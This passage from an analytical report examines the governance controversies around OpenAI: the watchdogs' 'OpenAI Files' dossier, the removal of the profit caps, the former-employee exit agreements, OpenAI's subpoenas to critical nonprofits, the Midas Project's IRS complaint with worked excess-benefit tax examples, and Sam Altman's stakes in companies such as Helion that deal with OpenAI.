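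Most of the material in "The OpenAI Files" was already public. Nolan wrote that media outlets had published much of it over the years, and Field noted that The Verge and others had often covered it as separate stories. The watchdogs described it as a collection of "publicly documented concerns." They brought this material together and drew charts of OpenAI's corporate structure and Altman's investments. Field called both charts best guesses.

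The Verge reported four months later that Johnston had also spoken confidentially with former employees and other people close to OpenAI. These conversations may have helped him decide which public stories to trust, but readers had no way to judge them.

OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune. Its answers to the main claims come from what its leaders said on other occasions.

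### The end of the profit caps

*The OpenAI Files* said that OpenAI planned to remove the limits on what investors could earn. Altman had already told reporters in May 2025, when OpenAI revised its plan, that it would go ahead with removing the caps, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI dials back conversion plan, nonprofit to retain control*. OpenAI removed them that October, when its restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares.

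The two sides disagreed about the reason. OpenAI said the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort," but not in a world with many strong AI companies. If a single company developed AGI and took over most of the economy's work, its investors could become extremely rich, and a cap would send most of that wealth to the nonprofit. With ten competing companies, none would earn enough for the caps to matter much, and the caps would only complicate OpenAI's finances.

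Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* offers a good reply. If OpenAI no longer expects enormous profits, the caps cost investors nothing, and they would have little reason to press for their removal. Investors reportedly did press for it, which suggests they still thought enormous profits were possible. They could also have wanted ordinary shares because these are easier to value and sell than a capped claim on future profits. But that alone would not explain removing the cap, since the company could have kept some limit on what each share may pay.

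Microsoft's position also suggests that the caps mattered. According to press reports, it could collect at most $92 billion under the old terms. After the restructuring, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's 26% of the company at $130 billion, which would make Microsoft's 27% worth about $135 billion. If the reported cap was accurate and did not rise over time, Microsoft's shares were worth more on the first day than it could ever have received under that cap.

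The nonprofit received something in exchange, so it didn't necessarily lose the same amount. Whether it gained overall depends on how successful the company becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that all the investors' caps total $1 trillion, leaving aside the nonprofit's small capped stake and its new warrant for more shares.

| Total profit the company ever pays out | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
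|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with shares if total profits stay below about $1.35 trillion. Above that, it does worse, and the gap grows quickly. The warrant would narrow the gap, and selling new shares to other investors would widen it.

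The watchdogs were concerned with the last row. They accepted OpenAI's claim that it might automate most human labor, in which case the caps would have mattered enormously. In a less spectacular future, the nonprofit made a good trade, but the front page doesn't indicate this. The watchdogs' emphasis is defensible, because a charity founded to share the gains from AGI should perhaps care most about the case in which those gains are huge. But a regulator judging whether the exchange was fair would have to estimate how likely each outcome was.

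The related claim about pressure from investors is well supported. *The OpenAI Files* says OpenAI "admitted" that it was changing its structure to satisfy them, and the company had told California in writing that recent investments depended on such changes. In May, Altman gave a more favorable account, calling the revised plan a compromise that worked "well enough for investors" to keep funding the company. He also said that some investors did not care about OpenAI's mission and that he was "happy not to have their money," Fortune (2025) reported. These accounts are compatible, since a company can turn away some investors and still change its structure to satisfy others.

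### Control in name only

The watchdogs worded their second main claim more carefully. They wrote that OpenAI was portraying itself as preserving the nonprofit's control "while potentially disempowering the nonprofit." Their concern was that the board might no longer have all the authority it needed.

Board chair Bret Taylor said in May that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI and would continue to do so, in a statement quoted by The Decoder. His assurance was hard to test at that stage because the revised plan lacked details, and BusinessWorld found it unclear how much control the nonprofit would have.

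The dispute was partly about what control means. The nonprofit could appoint and dismiss the PBC's directors, but those directors would no longer have to put the mission first, so the nonprofit would need to monitor them more closely to get the same result. That would be difficult for a board that had already failed once to uphold a dismissal.

The final terms were better than the watchdogs expected in one respect. The attorneys general required the PBC's directors to consider only the charitable mission when deciding safety and security questions, which Not For Private Gain welcomed. The watchdogs' June statement that the PBC would lack a fiduciary duty to humanity is therefore no longer accurate. On everything else, such as prices or which products to build, the directors may balance the mission against other interests.

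The evidence so far that the nonprofit uses its power is mixed at best. Not For Private Gain (2026) found early signs that it was not supervising the company as closely as the agreements intended, but acknowledged that much of the relevant information was private. The watchdogs' claim was too pessimistic about the rules, though it may still prove right about how the nonprofit acts under them.

Some later criticism has confused share ownership with control. Fortune, for example, wrote in February 2026 that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control" because it held only 26% of the company. The other shareholders, who own the 74%, receive that part of any profits but do not appoint the board. Showing that the nonprofit is weak requires evidence about how its directors behave, rather than the size of its shareholding.

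### Exit agreements and earned equity

The best-documented claim in the dossier concerns the exit papers OpenAI gave employees, which involved both non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Many companies require a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if everything in it is true and public.

The front page quotes a May 2024 article by Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen OpenAI's agreement barring former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. An employee who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

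Altman replied that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He also apologized for the terms. Quartz reported that he wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

A few days later Piper published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, employees had seven days to sign long and complicated exit papers, which left little time to find a lawyer. A separation letter gave employees with vested units, OpenAI's form of equity, 60 days to sign away any legal claims against the company "in order to retain such Units." The blog mhlakhani (2024) reproduces this passage from the article, in which Piper adds that employees received nothing for their silence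 except the equity they already had.

Altman's answer does not contradict any of this, because a threat can work without being carried out. If an employer withheld final paychecks until workers promised never to criticize the firm, it might later say truthfully that everyone was paid, but only because everyone had signed. The watchdogs were right on this point, and they could rely on OpenAI's own documents rather than on a disgruntled former employee.

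Their further claim that Altman knew about the threat is less certain. The watchdogs noted that he had signed documents giving OpenAI the power to take back equity, and the press also reported this. But according to Piper, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then the head of human resources, signed the letter that stated the demand plainly. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the restrictive agreement itself. Altman's signature shows that he could have read the provisions, but a chief executive signs many long documents and might not study every clause or know how his staff used it. That excuse is harder to accept from Kwon, since he signed the letter.

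Within days, OpenAI began releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was removing the clauses from its exit papers and would never take away vested equity. The new policy was a year old when the dossier appeared. The article quoted on the dossier's front page is in the present tense, so a reader could easily think the agreements were still in use.

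The episode is relevant because a nonprofit's board and its regulators need people inside the company to tell them when something goes wrong, and OpenAI had used stakes in its for-profit business to keep such people quiet. The episode does not show that anybody took money from the charity.

### Proposed reforms and press coverage

The watchdogs argued that OpenAI could still return to its mission and grouped their proposals under responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. They wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission ahead of other obligations and accept strong oversight of its past commitments. Filonov adds that they called for continued nonprofit control, more accountability from managers and a new investigation of Altman. AI News' *‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Accountability in the Race to AGI* also lists clear disclosure of investors' influence and leaders'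 conflicts of interest among their demands.

The proposed investigation was among the more useful ideas. OpenAI had published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders could not see how the lawyers handled the allegations that Altman had misled directors. Keeping the profit caps would have been harder, because SoftBank and other investors had made some of their money conditional on the restructuring. A serious case for the caps needed to explain how OpenAI could pay for its computers without that money, or why it should build more slowly.

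Most of these proposals depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Public Citizen and the California coalition had asked attorneys general to use particular legal powers, whereas "The OpenAI Files" mainly described what a better OpenAI would do. Filonov doubted that anyone would make Altman adopt the proposals, since the company was doing fine and the two watchdog groups could only observe. The Midas Project later filed a complaint with the Internal Revenue Service.

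Fortune, The Verge and TechCrunch all covered the launch, mostly by describing the site's contents. Few articles tested the claims, and some introduced mistakes. Rebecca Bellan's TechCrunch article, which NASCUS reprinted as *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*, says that senior employees tried to remove Altman in 2023 over "deceptive and chaotic behavior." In the dossier, that phrase describes complaints at his first start-up, years before OpenAI existed. AI News, whose writer used ChatGPT to help with the article, said that OpenAI had already removed the profit caps, but in June 2025 OpenAI had only announced that it would remove them.

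AI News also asked why, if the aim was to make AGI developers accountable, the Files examined only OpenAI and not Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta. That is a fair objection to the claims about rushed safety tests and secrecy, because other companies could have the same faults and readers had no basis for comparison. It is weaker against the claims about the restructuring, because OpenAI grew out of a charity and made promises that its competitors never did. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were also public benefit corporations, but, as Fortune pointed out, only OpenAI's would be under a nonprofit's control.

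### The subpoena to the Midas Project

Because the dossier targeted only OpenAI, readers might wonder who paid for it. The two groups stated on the site that they had received no funding, editorial direction or support of any kind from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI.

OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed Johnston and the Midas Project, demanding evidence for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, although the Midas Project was not a party to it. On the evening of August 19, 2025, a man brought legal papers to Johnston's home while Johnston was away in California, and his roommate messaged him about it. Johnston eventually received the two 15-page subpoenas by email, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

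OpenAI demanded the names of everyone who had funded the Midas Project, with dates and amounts, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston said he would not have minded a question about Musk. He told Field that if Musk was behind the group, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it," because it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

At least six other nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, including the San Francisco Foundation, which had led the April petition, and Encode, a small AI policy group. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that several of them considered the subpoenas intimidation.

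OpenAI gave a different account of the subpoenas, saying they were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, The Decoder reported. Kwon wrote that the company was defending itself against Musk, who he said was trying to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. Kwon said the other groups also seemed to oppose it and could in theory have Musk's backing. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told reporters that the critics kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them," and that their backers might own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder.

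O'Leary had identified a real gap in statements like the one on the watchdogs' site. A group can truthfully say that no competitor has given it money even if one of its donors owns many shares in a competitor, and readers of a report that could affect the value of such companies have some interest in knowing that. This is a reason to ask about donors, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed the Midas Project's communications about the restructuring. In explaining why groups other than Encode were included, Kwon raised a possibility but gave no evidence for it.

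James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field he found it "really hard" to see how Musk's supposed funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit. In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to take it over said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and added that he might be risking his career by saying so.

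The timing does not prove that the dossier provoked the subpoena. The Midas Project had also organized an open letter about the restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed, and OpenAI sent similar demands to groups uninvolved in *The OpenAI Files*. By October, the dossier's co-publisher, the Tech Oversight Project, had not reported receiving a subpoena, which would be strange if OpenAI had simply wanted to punish the people behind the site.

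Complying fully with OpenAI's requests would have exposed Johnston's sources. His files contained confidential conversations with former employees, some of whom had once risked losing their equity for criticizing the company, and private information about people who had signed the letter. Lawyers told him that the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything, and by October he had avoided doing so. He then tried to buy insurance against future legal costs, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

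## The Midas Project's complaint to the IRS

On July 10, 2025, about six weeks before OpenAI's subpoena reached Tyler Johnston's home, the Midas Project announced that it had filed a complaint with the IRS accusing OpenAI of breaking the rules for tax-exempt charities. Many of the complaint's concerns had appeared in the dossier a month earlier, but tax law is narrower. The IRS needs a reason to suspect that a charity has stopped serving its purpose or that its money has gone to the wrong people, and it does not judge whether a chief executive is a good manager.

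Press reports and the Midas Project's statement on X outline the allegations but do not include the complaint's full text or supporting documents. These sources are not ideal. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman's Alleged Tax Law Violations*, calls the filing a "suit," although a complaint to the IRS does not start a court case. *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025) appeared in The Shib Daily, the official publication of a cryptocurrency project. The two articles agree with each other and with the dossier on the main points, so the outline is probably right, but they contain little information about the strength of the Midas Project's evidence.

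### Who decides whether a charity stays exempt

OpenAI had written in its reply to the California coalition's petition that tax status was for the IRS to decide, and that Attorney General Bonta's office had said so in April 2025.

The California attorney general's office had written to Elon Musk's lawyers on April 14, refusing to make him a "relator," a private person whom the state allows to sue in its name. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) put the refusal before the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit the next day. The sentence about tax comes from OpenAI's description of the letter, and news accounts focus on other reasons for the refusal. Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the office did not see how Musk's action would serve the public interest. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman,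 OpenAI* (2025), the office also thought he wanted the charity's assets for himself, and a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome.

OpenAI was right about how responsibilities are divided. The IRS decides whether to revoke a federal tax exemption, subject to review by the federal courts, but it cannot appoint a new board or transfer the assets to another charity. State tax agencies make their own decisions about state taxes. The Midas Project therefore took its tax complaint to the right agency, but the IRS could not order the stronger or more independent nonprofit that the watchdogs mainly wanted.

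### What the complaint alleged

The most prominent allegation concerned Sam Altman. He was both a director of the nonprofit and chief executive of the company, so he had a role on each side of any negotiation between them. He signed the nonprofit's 2024 tax return as "Dir/Pres/CEO" (OpenAI, 2025). The Midas Project argued that he might receive shares worth billions of dollars if the restructuring went ahead, since investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

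OpenAI responded that Altman had no direct equity in the company and declined to comment further, Singh reported. It had said before that it had made no decision about shares for its leaders. The response was relevant because it suggested that Altman had not yet received excessive equity, but the complaint was about shares he might get later. Having no "direct" equity also does not rule out an interest held through an investment fund.

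The second group of allegations concerned other directors with ties to OpenAI's customers and partners. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, co-founded Sierra, which resells OpenAI's models to businesses. Adam D'Angelo is chief executive of Quora, an OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, runs data centers and stands to gain from demand for computing power. The complaint also listed Altman's investments in companies that work with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion and the payments company Stripe.

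The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI was preparing to abandon safeguards it had described to the IRS to keep its tax exemption. According to The Shib Daily, the safeguards concerned managerial control, the priority of the mission over profit, and conflicts of interest.

Finally, the complaint accused the nonprofit of using grants to support the company's sales. The group wrote that the nonprofit often gave API credits, which prepay for other software to use OpenAI's models. It argued that such grants "subsidize demand for the for-profit and create captive customers." Its main example was NextGenAI, a $50 million program for universities and hospitals, which allegedly required recipients to use OpenAI's tools.

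Johnston also repeated the dossier's point that OpenAI was changing its structure for investors. That alone doesn't break the tax rules, because a charity may restructure to attract money.

### From Form 13909 to an examination

Anyone may file the IRS's *Form 13909, Tax-Exempt Organization Complaint (Referral)* (2023), which asks for the organization's details, a description of the alleged violation and any supporting documents. The form is optional, and an IRS fact sheet also lists a telephone number for complaints.

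Under this procedure, analysts in Dallas read the complaint, research the organization and decide whether there is enough to justify an examination (the IRS's term for an audit). In an examination, the IRS can demand records that the public never sees. At OpenAI, the most useful would be board minutes, contracts with directors' companies, and the valuation that supposedly justified the nonprofit's stake in 2019. A complaint based on newspaper articles can be worthwhile if it leads an examiner to the right documents.

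The IRS will not tell The Midas Project whether it has opened an examination or what it found. The agency says it cannot disclose this because section 6103 of the tax code makes tax information confidential. It used to send a letter confirming receipt to complainants who gave a return address, but it now directs complaints to an online tip page and no longer sends the letter.

This secrecy protects charities. Without it, a competitor could file a weak complaint, wait for the IRS to open a routine inquiry and then tell the charity's donors about it. Politicians could also more easily embarrass a charity by leaking its tax affairs. But secrecy also prevents the Midas Project from knowing whether the IRS has rejected its complaint or is still examining it. OpenAI is free to discuss its own tax affairs, and if it sells shares to the public, it may have to disclose an examination that matters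 to investors.

People with inside information can also use a separate IRS program that pays whistleblowers whose evidence helps the agency collect unpaid tax. A 2019 law lets the IRS tell them when it has referred their case for audit. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* that IRS officials were working with whistleblowers' help to improve exempt groups' compliance. An employee who had seen the terms of a director's contract could tell the IRS much more than an outside group could.

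| Possible outcome | What it would mean for OpenAI | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| No examination | Nothing | Not from the IRS |
| Examination, no changes | The IRS closes the case | Only if OpenAI disclosed it |
| Warning or negotiated agreement | The nonprofit keeps its exemption and changes its practices | Usually not |
| Tax on an excess benefit | The insider pays the tax and should return the excess | Probably, since Form 990 asks about such deals |
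| Revocation | The nonprofit loses its exemption | Yes, because the IRS publishes the names of organizations that lose it |

The IRS's *Determination Letter 202409018* (2024), sent to an organization whose name the agency redacted, illustrates what revocation involves. Donors could no longer deduct their gifts. The organization had to file ordinary income tax returns where required, and it had 90 days to challenge the decision in one of three federal courts.

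Losing its tax exemption would cost OpenAI's nonprofit far more now than when the complaint was filed. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax on all its 2024 revenue would have been about $145,000, even without deductions. If it lost its exemption now and then sold $10 billion of its OpenAI shares, which cost it almost nothing, it would owe around $2.1 billion.

That money would come out of the charity's grants, and state law would still require the remaining assets to be used for charity. The tax on excess benefit transactions looks more suitable for most of what the Midas Project alleged.

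### An invented grant of $1 billion

Suppose a charity gives its chief executive shares worth $1 billion for services worth $200 million. The excess benefit is $800 million. The executive owes a first tax of 25% of that, or $200 million, and must also return the $800 million with interest. If the executive doesn't return the excess in time, they also owe a second tax of 200% of it, or $1.6 billion.

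| | Excess returned in time | Excess not returned |
|---|---|---|
| First tax, 25% of $800 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Second tax, 200% of $800 million | None | $1.6 billion |
| Total tax | $200 million | $1.8 billion |
| Returned to the charity | $800 million, plus interest | Nothing so far |

The second tax exists mainly to deter executives from refusing to repay. An executive who repays in time gives up the full $1 billion, plus interest, and has in effect worked for nothing. If the executive refuses, they owe the government $1.8 billion, considerably more than the shares were worth, and the charity is still short $800 million.

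Directors who knowingly approved the deal risk far less because their 10% tax is capped at $20,000. Without the cap, it would come to $80 million. A $20,000 tax is not much of a deterrent for the directors of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The result depends mostly on the $200 million figure. If the executive's services were worth $700 million, the excess would be $300 million and the first tax $75 million. Treasury regulations let a charity compare its pay with that of similar for-profit businesses, whose founders sometimes own enormous stakes. OpenAI's board could also point to Altman's low salary. *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows* (Carson and Metz, 2024) puts the previous year's figure at $73,546. A board may compensate someone for past underpayment, but a few years at this salary would not by themselves justify a grant of several billion dollars.

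The insider ordinarily has to show that the pay was reasonable, but the regulations allow a charity to shift that burden to the IRS. The law presumes the pay was reasonable if people with no conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on appropriate data about comparable pay, and promptly recorded their reasons. The IRS then has to produce enough contrary evidence to overcome the data. In the invented case, the IRS might show that the board's consultants compared the executive only with founders who had put their own money into their companies.

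OpenAI's board might have been able to meet these conditions even if the Midas Project was right about the directors' ties. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* lists nine directors at the time of the restructuring, eight of whom OpenAI considered independent. The five other than Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi could still have voted on whether to give Altman shares, provided they had no conflicts of their own.

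Under the regulations, a director does not count as disinterested if he approves an insider's pay and that insider approves a deal that benefits the director. If Altman had voted for a contract with Sierra, for example, Taylor could not have helped establish the presumption for Altman's shares. Press accounts of the complaint do not report such an exchange, but an examiner could check the minutes for one.

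The tax also may not apply, because the shares would come from OpenAI's company rather than from the nonprofit. The regulations cover benefits from a corporation if a charity owns more than half of its stock, by vote or by value. The nonprofit owns only 26% by value, but the IRS would have a good argument that its special governance stock amounts to a majority by vote. OpenAI could answer that the other shareholders have votes too, and the result might depend on how a court counted the votes.

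### Which allegations describe something that happened

The complaint combined accusations about past grants with warnings about a deal that OpenAI had not yet made.

| Allegation | Status in July 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman may receive shares | Future risk | The ownership split OpenAI published lists no separate stake for him |
| Directors have ties to customers and partners | Conflicts the board could manage | The same, though individual contracts may raise further questions |
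| OpenAI will abandon safeguards | A plan | Partly carried out |
| Grants support the company's sales | Completed transactions, if the nonprofit paid for them | The same |

Altman's position on both sides of the restructuring was a conflict of interest, and the board needed to keep him out of any decision about his own reward. But the IRS could not have taxed him in July 2025 for shares he might receive later, because a conflict does not become an excess benefit until the insider gets something. If OpenAI's board had planned to give him the 7% that Bloomberg reported in 2024, the stake would have been worth $21 billion at the new valuation. The Midas Project was useful mainly as an early warning to the directors that at least one outside group was watching.

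The other directors' ties already existed, but the press accounts do not identify a deal on unfair terms. Suppose Sierra pays OpenAI $10 million a year for services, the same price any other customer would pay. Taylor has a conflict of interest and should not negotiate the contract for OpenAI, but Sierra has received no excess benefit. If other customers would have paid $13 million, the discount is worth $3 million and the tax may apply. Sierra itself would normally count as an insider only if Taylor and other insiders together held more than 35% of its voting power. Otherwise, the IRS might have to show how much of the discount reached Taylor personally.

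The case against Ogunlesi is weaker because a data-center investor may profit from OpenAI's growth without signing a contract with OpenAI, and the tax on excess benefits does not apply to gains from a general improvement in the market. His position could still bias his judgment about how fast the company should expand.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how well OpenAI manages such conflicts. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed details of the audit committee's role in reviewing conflicts, including his. The tax rules encourage having a committee review conflicts, but without the audit committee's minutes or decisions, outsiders can't tell whether it has ever rejected anything.

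The allegation about safeguards held up better than the one about Altman's shares, because OpenAI later carried out part of the plan. The profit caps are gone, and the mission no longer takes precedence on every question. But the prediction about managerial control was at least partly wrong, since the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. A charity does not automatically break the law by departing from what it told the IRS, but it loses the protection of its exemption letter if the facts have changed in an important way, and the IRS can then review the new arrangement afresh.

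Some tax specialists saw no problem with OpenAI's structure as it stood before the restructuring. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told Fortune (2024) that charitable and commercial motives "aren't necessarily mutually exclusive." He said that where they conflict, the arrangement is acceptable as long as the nonprofit's goal takes precedence. He thought this might explain why no one had heard of the IRS or an attorney general challenging OpenAI. Some other experts had told Beaty a month earlier that OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its structure.

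Jones's view fits the older court decisions about charities and their business partners, which depended largely on control. His view also applied only if the mission came first, and he spoke before OpenAI published its plan to change that rule. Under the new structure, an examiner would want to see whether the nonprofit had ever made the company choose its mission over money.

The allegation about grants is the only one that clearly concerns finished transactions, and it can be partly tested against the nonprofit's accounts. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million. It awarded a total of about $41 million that year to more than 200 organizations, according to the *New York Times* article excerpted by Slashdot. So it could not have paid for the whole $50 million NextGenAI program that year. Either the program was to run beyond 2025 or the company paid for some or all of it.

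Who paid for the credits matters because a company may hand out free samples, but a charity is not supposed to buy them on the company's behalf. Suppose a university receives $1 million in credits that cost the company $400,000 in computing. If the nonprofit buys the credits at full price, the company earns $600,000 from a charitable grant, and before the restructuring nearly all of that gain would have belonged to investors. If the company gives the credits away, no charitable money is spent, and the company has spent $400,000 to win a customer, as software firms often do with universities.

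Even credits that the nonprofit paid for might be lawful. A researcher who wants to study how OpenAI's models fail needs access to those models, and the company's gain is incidental to the research. A grant that requires a hospital to use OpenAI's models is harder to defend, because the hospital could otherwise choose among several suppliers. The rule on private benefit depends on details like these, which the press accounts don't include.

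The nonprofit's 2024 grants don't look much like a sales program, since only $1.35 million went to anything other than safety. An examiner would still want to know how much of the total was cash and how much was credits. If the allegation proved correct, the IRS would have trouble finding a suitable penalty, because the excess-benefit tax applies only to insiders. For a benefit to outside investors, it would have to either revoke the nonprofit's tax exemption, which would be out of proportion to a few million dollars in credits, or reach some kind of agreement to end the practice.

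### No public sign of a result

By early December 2026 there was no evident public sign that the IRS had acted on the complaint. *Openai Inc*, a profile on the charity-rating site Charity Navigator, still described the organization as a 501(c)(3) in a version that cites news from March 2026. The profile also advises donors to proceed with caution because of a reported investigation, but that advisory concerns an event in January 2025, before the Midas Project complained. The *OpenAI Report Card* mentions scrutiny of OpenAI in 2026 by the House Oversight Committee, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, none of which decides whether a charity keeps its federal tax exemption.

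Continued exemption makes it unlikely that the IRS has completed a revocation, but it gives almost no indication of whether an examination is in progress. The House inquiry may not settle the matter either, because the tax-writing committees can obtain confidential tax information from the IRS, but other committees generally need special authorization.

The IRS generally has three years after a charity files its annual return to tax an excess benefit from that year. The restructuring took place in 2025, and the nonprofit filed its return for that year in 2026, so the IRS could act on a 2025 deal until 2029.

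## Outside investments of OpenAI's leaders: the allegations and the later evidence

In July 2025 the Midas Project told the IRS that several people who governed OpenAI's charity also owned or ran companies that did business with OpenAI. It was right about the ties, but it could not say what most of the stakes were worth or who had negotiated the contracts. The following spring, Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, and his lawyers questioned OpenAI's leaders about their investments under oath.

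### What the watchdogs knew in 2025

The watchdogs could name the companies because the OpenAI leaders' ties to them were mostly public. Sam Altman had invested in the fusion company Helion, the payments company Stripe, and Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-aging drugs.

These ties create different risks. OpenAI could undercharge Bret Taylor's Sierra and Adam D'Angelo's Quora, which are its customers. Helion hopes to sell electricity to OpenAI, which could pay too much or sign a contract it doesn't need. The watchdogs had not identified a contract between OpenAI and Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, which invests in data centers.

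The nonprofit's tax return covers only the nonprofit's own dealings, so it doesn't help in assessing the allegations. It listed no reportable business with directors' companies for 2024, the year OpenAI signed agreements with Helion and Reddit, companies in which Altman had large stakes.

### When a stake becomes a breach

Owning part of a supplier is not in itself a breach of a director's duty. The nonprofit's bylaws allow contracts with such a supplier if informed, disinterested directors approve them or the terms are fair. Delaware law applies much the same rule to directors of ordinary companies. If a director hides the stake or influences the decision, the approval no longer protects the contract, but fair terms still can.

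Suppose OpenAI's chief executive owns a third of a power company, and OpenAI buys a million megawatt-hours a year from it. If he doesn't disclose his stake, the other directors don't know that the deal needs extra care. If he discloses it but negotiates the price himself, they depend on a negotiator who gains from a high price. If OpenAI then pays $60 per megawatt-hour when other suppliers charge $50, it loses $10 million a year, and about $3.3 million of that belongs to him through his stake. A court could measure that loss, and the federal tax on excess benefits might also apply.

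He can also get much richer when OpenAI pays a fair price. If investors value the power company at $4 billion instead of $3 billion because it has a contract with a famous customer, his one-third stake gains $333 million and OpenAI loses nothing. The law doesn't forbid that gain. But someone who expects it is a poor judge of whether OpenAI needs the contract, so boards ask such people to stay out of the decision.

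### The holdings shown in court

On May 12, 2026, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with their market values at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) described the list and gave several of the values. The three largest holdings alone add up to about $2.6 billion, so the headline's "over $2 billion" is, if anything, low.

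The nine companies include Reddit, although Altman had sold his shares in it by the end of 2025. The others are Helion, Stripe, Retro, the chipmaker Cerebras and four smaller companies, among them the software firm Lattice and the drug developer Formation Bio.

The table sets Altman's main holdings beside those of other OpenAI leaders, including its president, Greg Brockman.

| Leader | Company | Business with OpenAI | Value reported from the trial |
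|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Helion | Agreements on future electricity | About $1.7 billion |
| Altman | Stripe | Terms not reported | $633 million |
| Altman | Retro Biosciences | Terms not reported | $258 million |
| Altman | Reddit | $200 million data deal | Sold; over $600 million when Reddit went public in 2024 |
| Altman | Cerebras | Computing contract of more than $20 billion | $3.2 million |
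| Brockman | Cerebras and Helion | As above | None |
| D'Angelo | Quora | Customer | None |
| Taylor | Sierra | Reseller and partner | None |
| Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners | No contract identified | None |

Forbes put Altman's fortune at $4 billion, so roughly two-thirds of it may be in companies that deal with OpenAI. That total is a poor measure of the conflict of interest. Stripe handles payments for many companies, so OpenAI's business is unlikely to change its value much, but Helion has no revenue, so the support of a well-known customer could matter a great deal.

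### Helion and the limits of recusal

Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and became its chairman that year. In 2021 he supplied $375 million of a $500 million funding round. He confirmed in court that he owns roughly a third of the company, a stake that GeekWire put at about $1.65 billion. That estimate is consistent with private investors' $5.4 billion valuation of Helion, but it is a value on paper, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce electricity commercially.

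Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed their first agreement in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms."

Under that definition, Altman could propose a partner and recommend it to the board, as long as he stepped aside for the final steps. This is better than voting on the contract, and his interest in Helion was no secret, since he had chaired it for seven years by then. But directors rely on their chief executive's advice, so they are more likely to approve a proposal he has vouched for. His job also made it harder to keep his two roles separate. He acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing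 energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he did so while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy.

There is no evidence yet that OpenAI lost money on Helion. Altman said OpenAI had never bought or received any of Helion's electricity, and that the 2024 agreement only gave it the opportunity to buy some later. Microsoft has also agreed to buy Helion's power, starting in 2028, which suggests that a large customer could want it for ordinary business reasons. But Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, so the comparison is imperfect.

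Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. A Helion spokesperson said he left so that Helion and OpenAI could explore future partnerships. Altman testified that he knew of a second agreement between them that month, but not its details.

The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. At that valuation, Altman's stake would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper, a gain of about $9 billion. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion, compared with about 8.5% at the earlier valuation of $5.4 billion.

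The board would have needed an independent opinion on the price, because the chief executive stood to gain many times what OpenAI would spend under the proposal. Helion's value may have risen quickly for good reasons, since the company had started building its first power plant the previous summer. According to the *Journal*, some OpenAI employees avoided the company chat channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

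### Reddit and disclosure to the board

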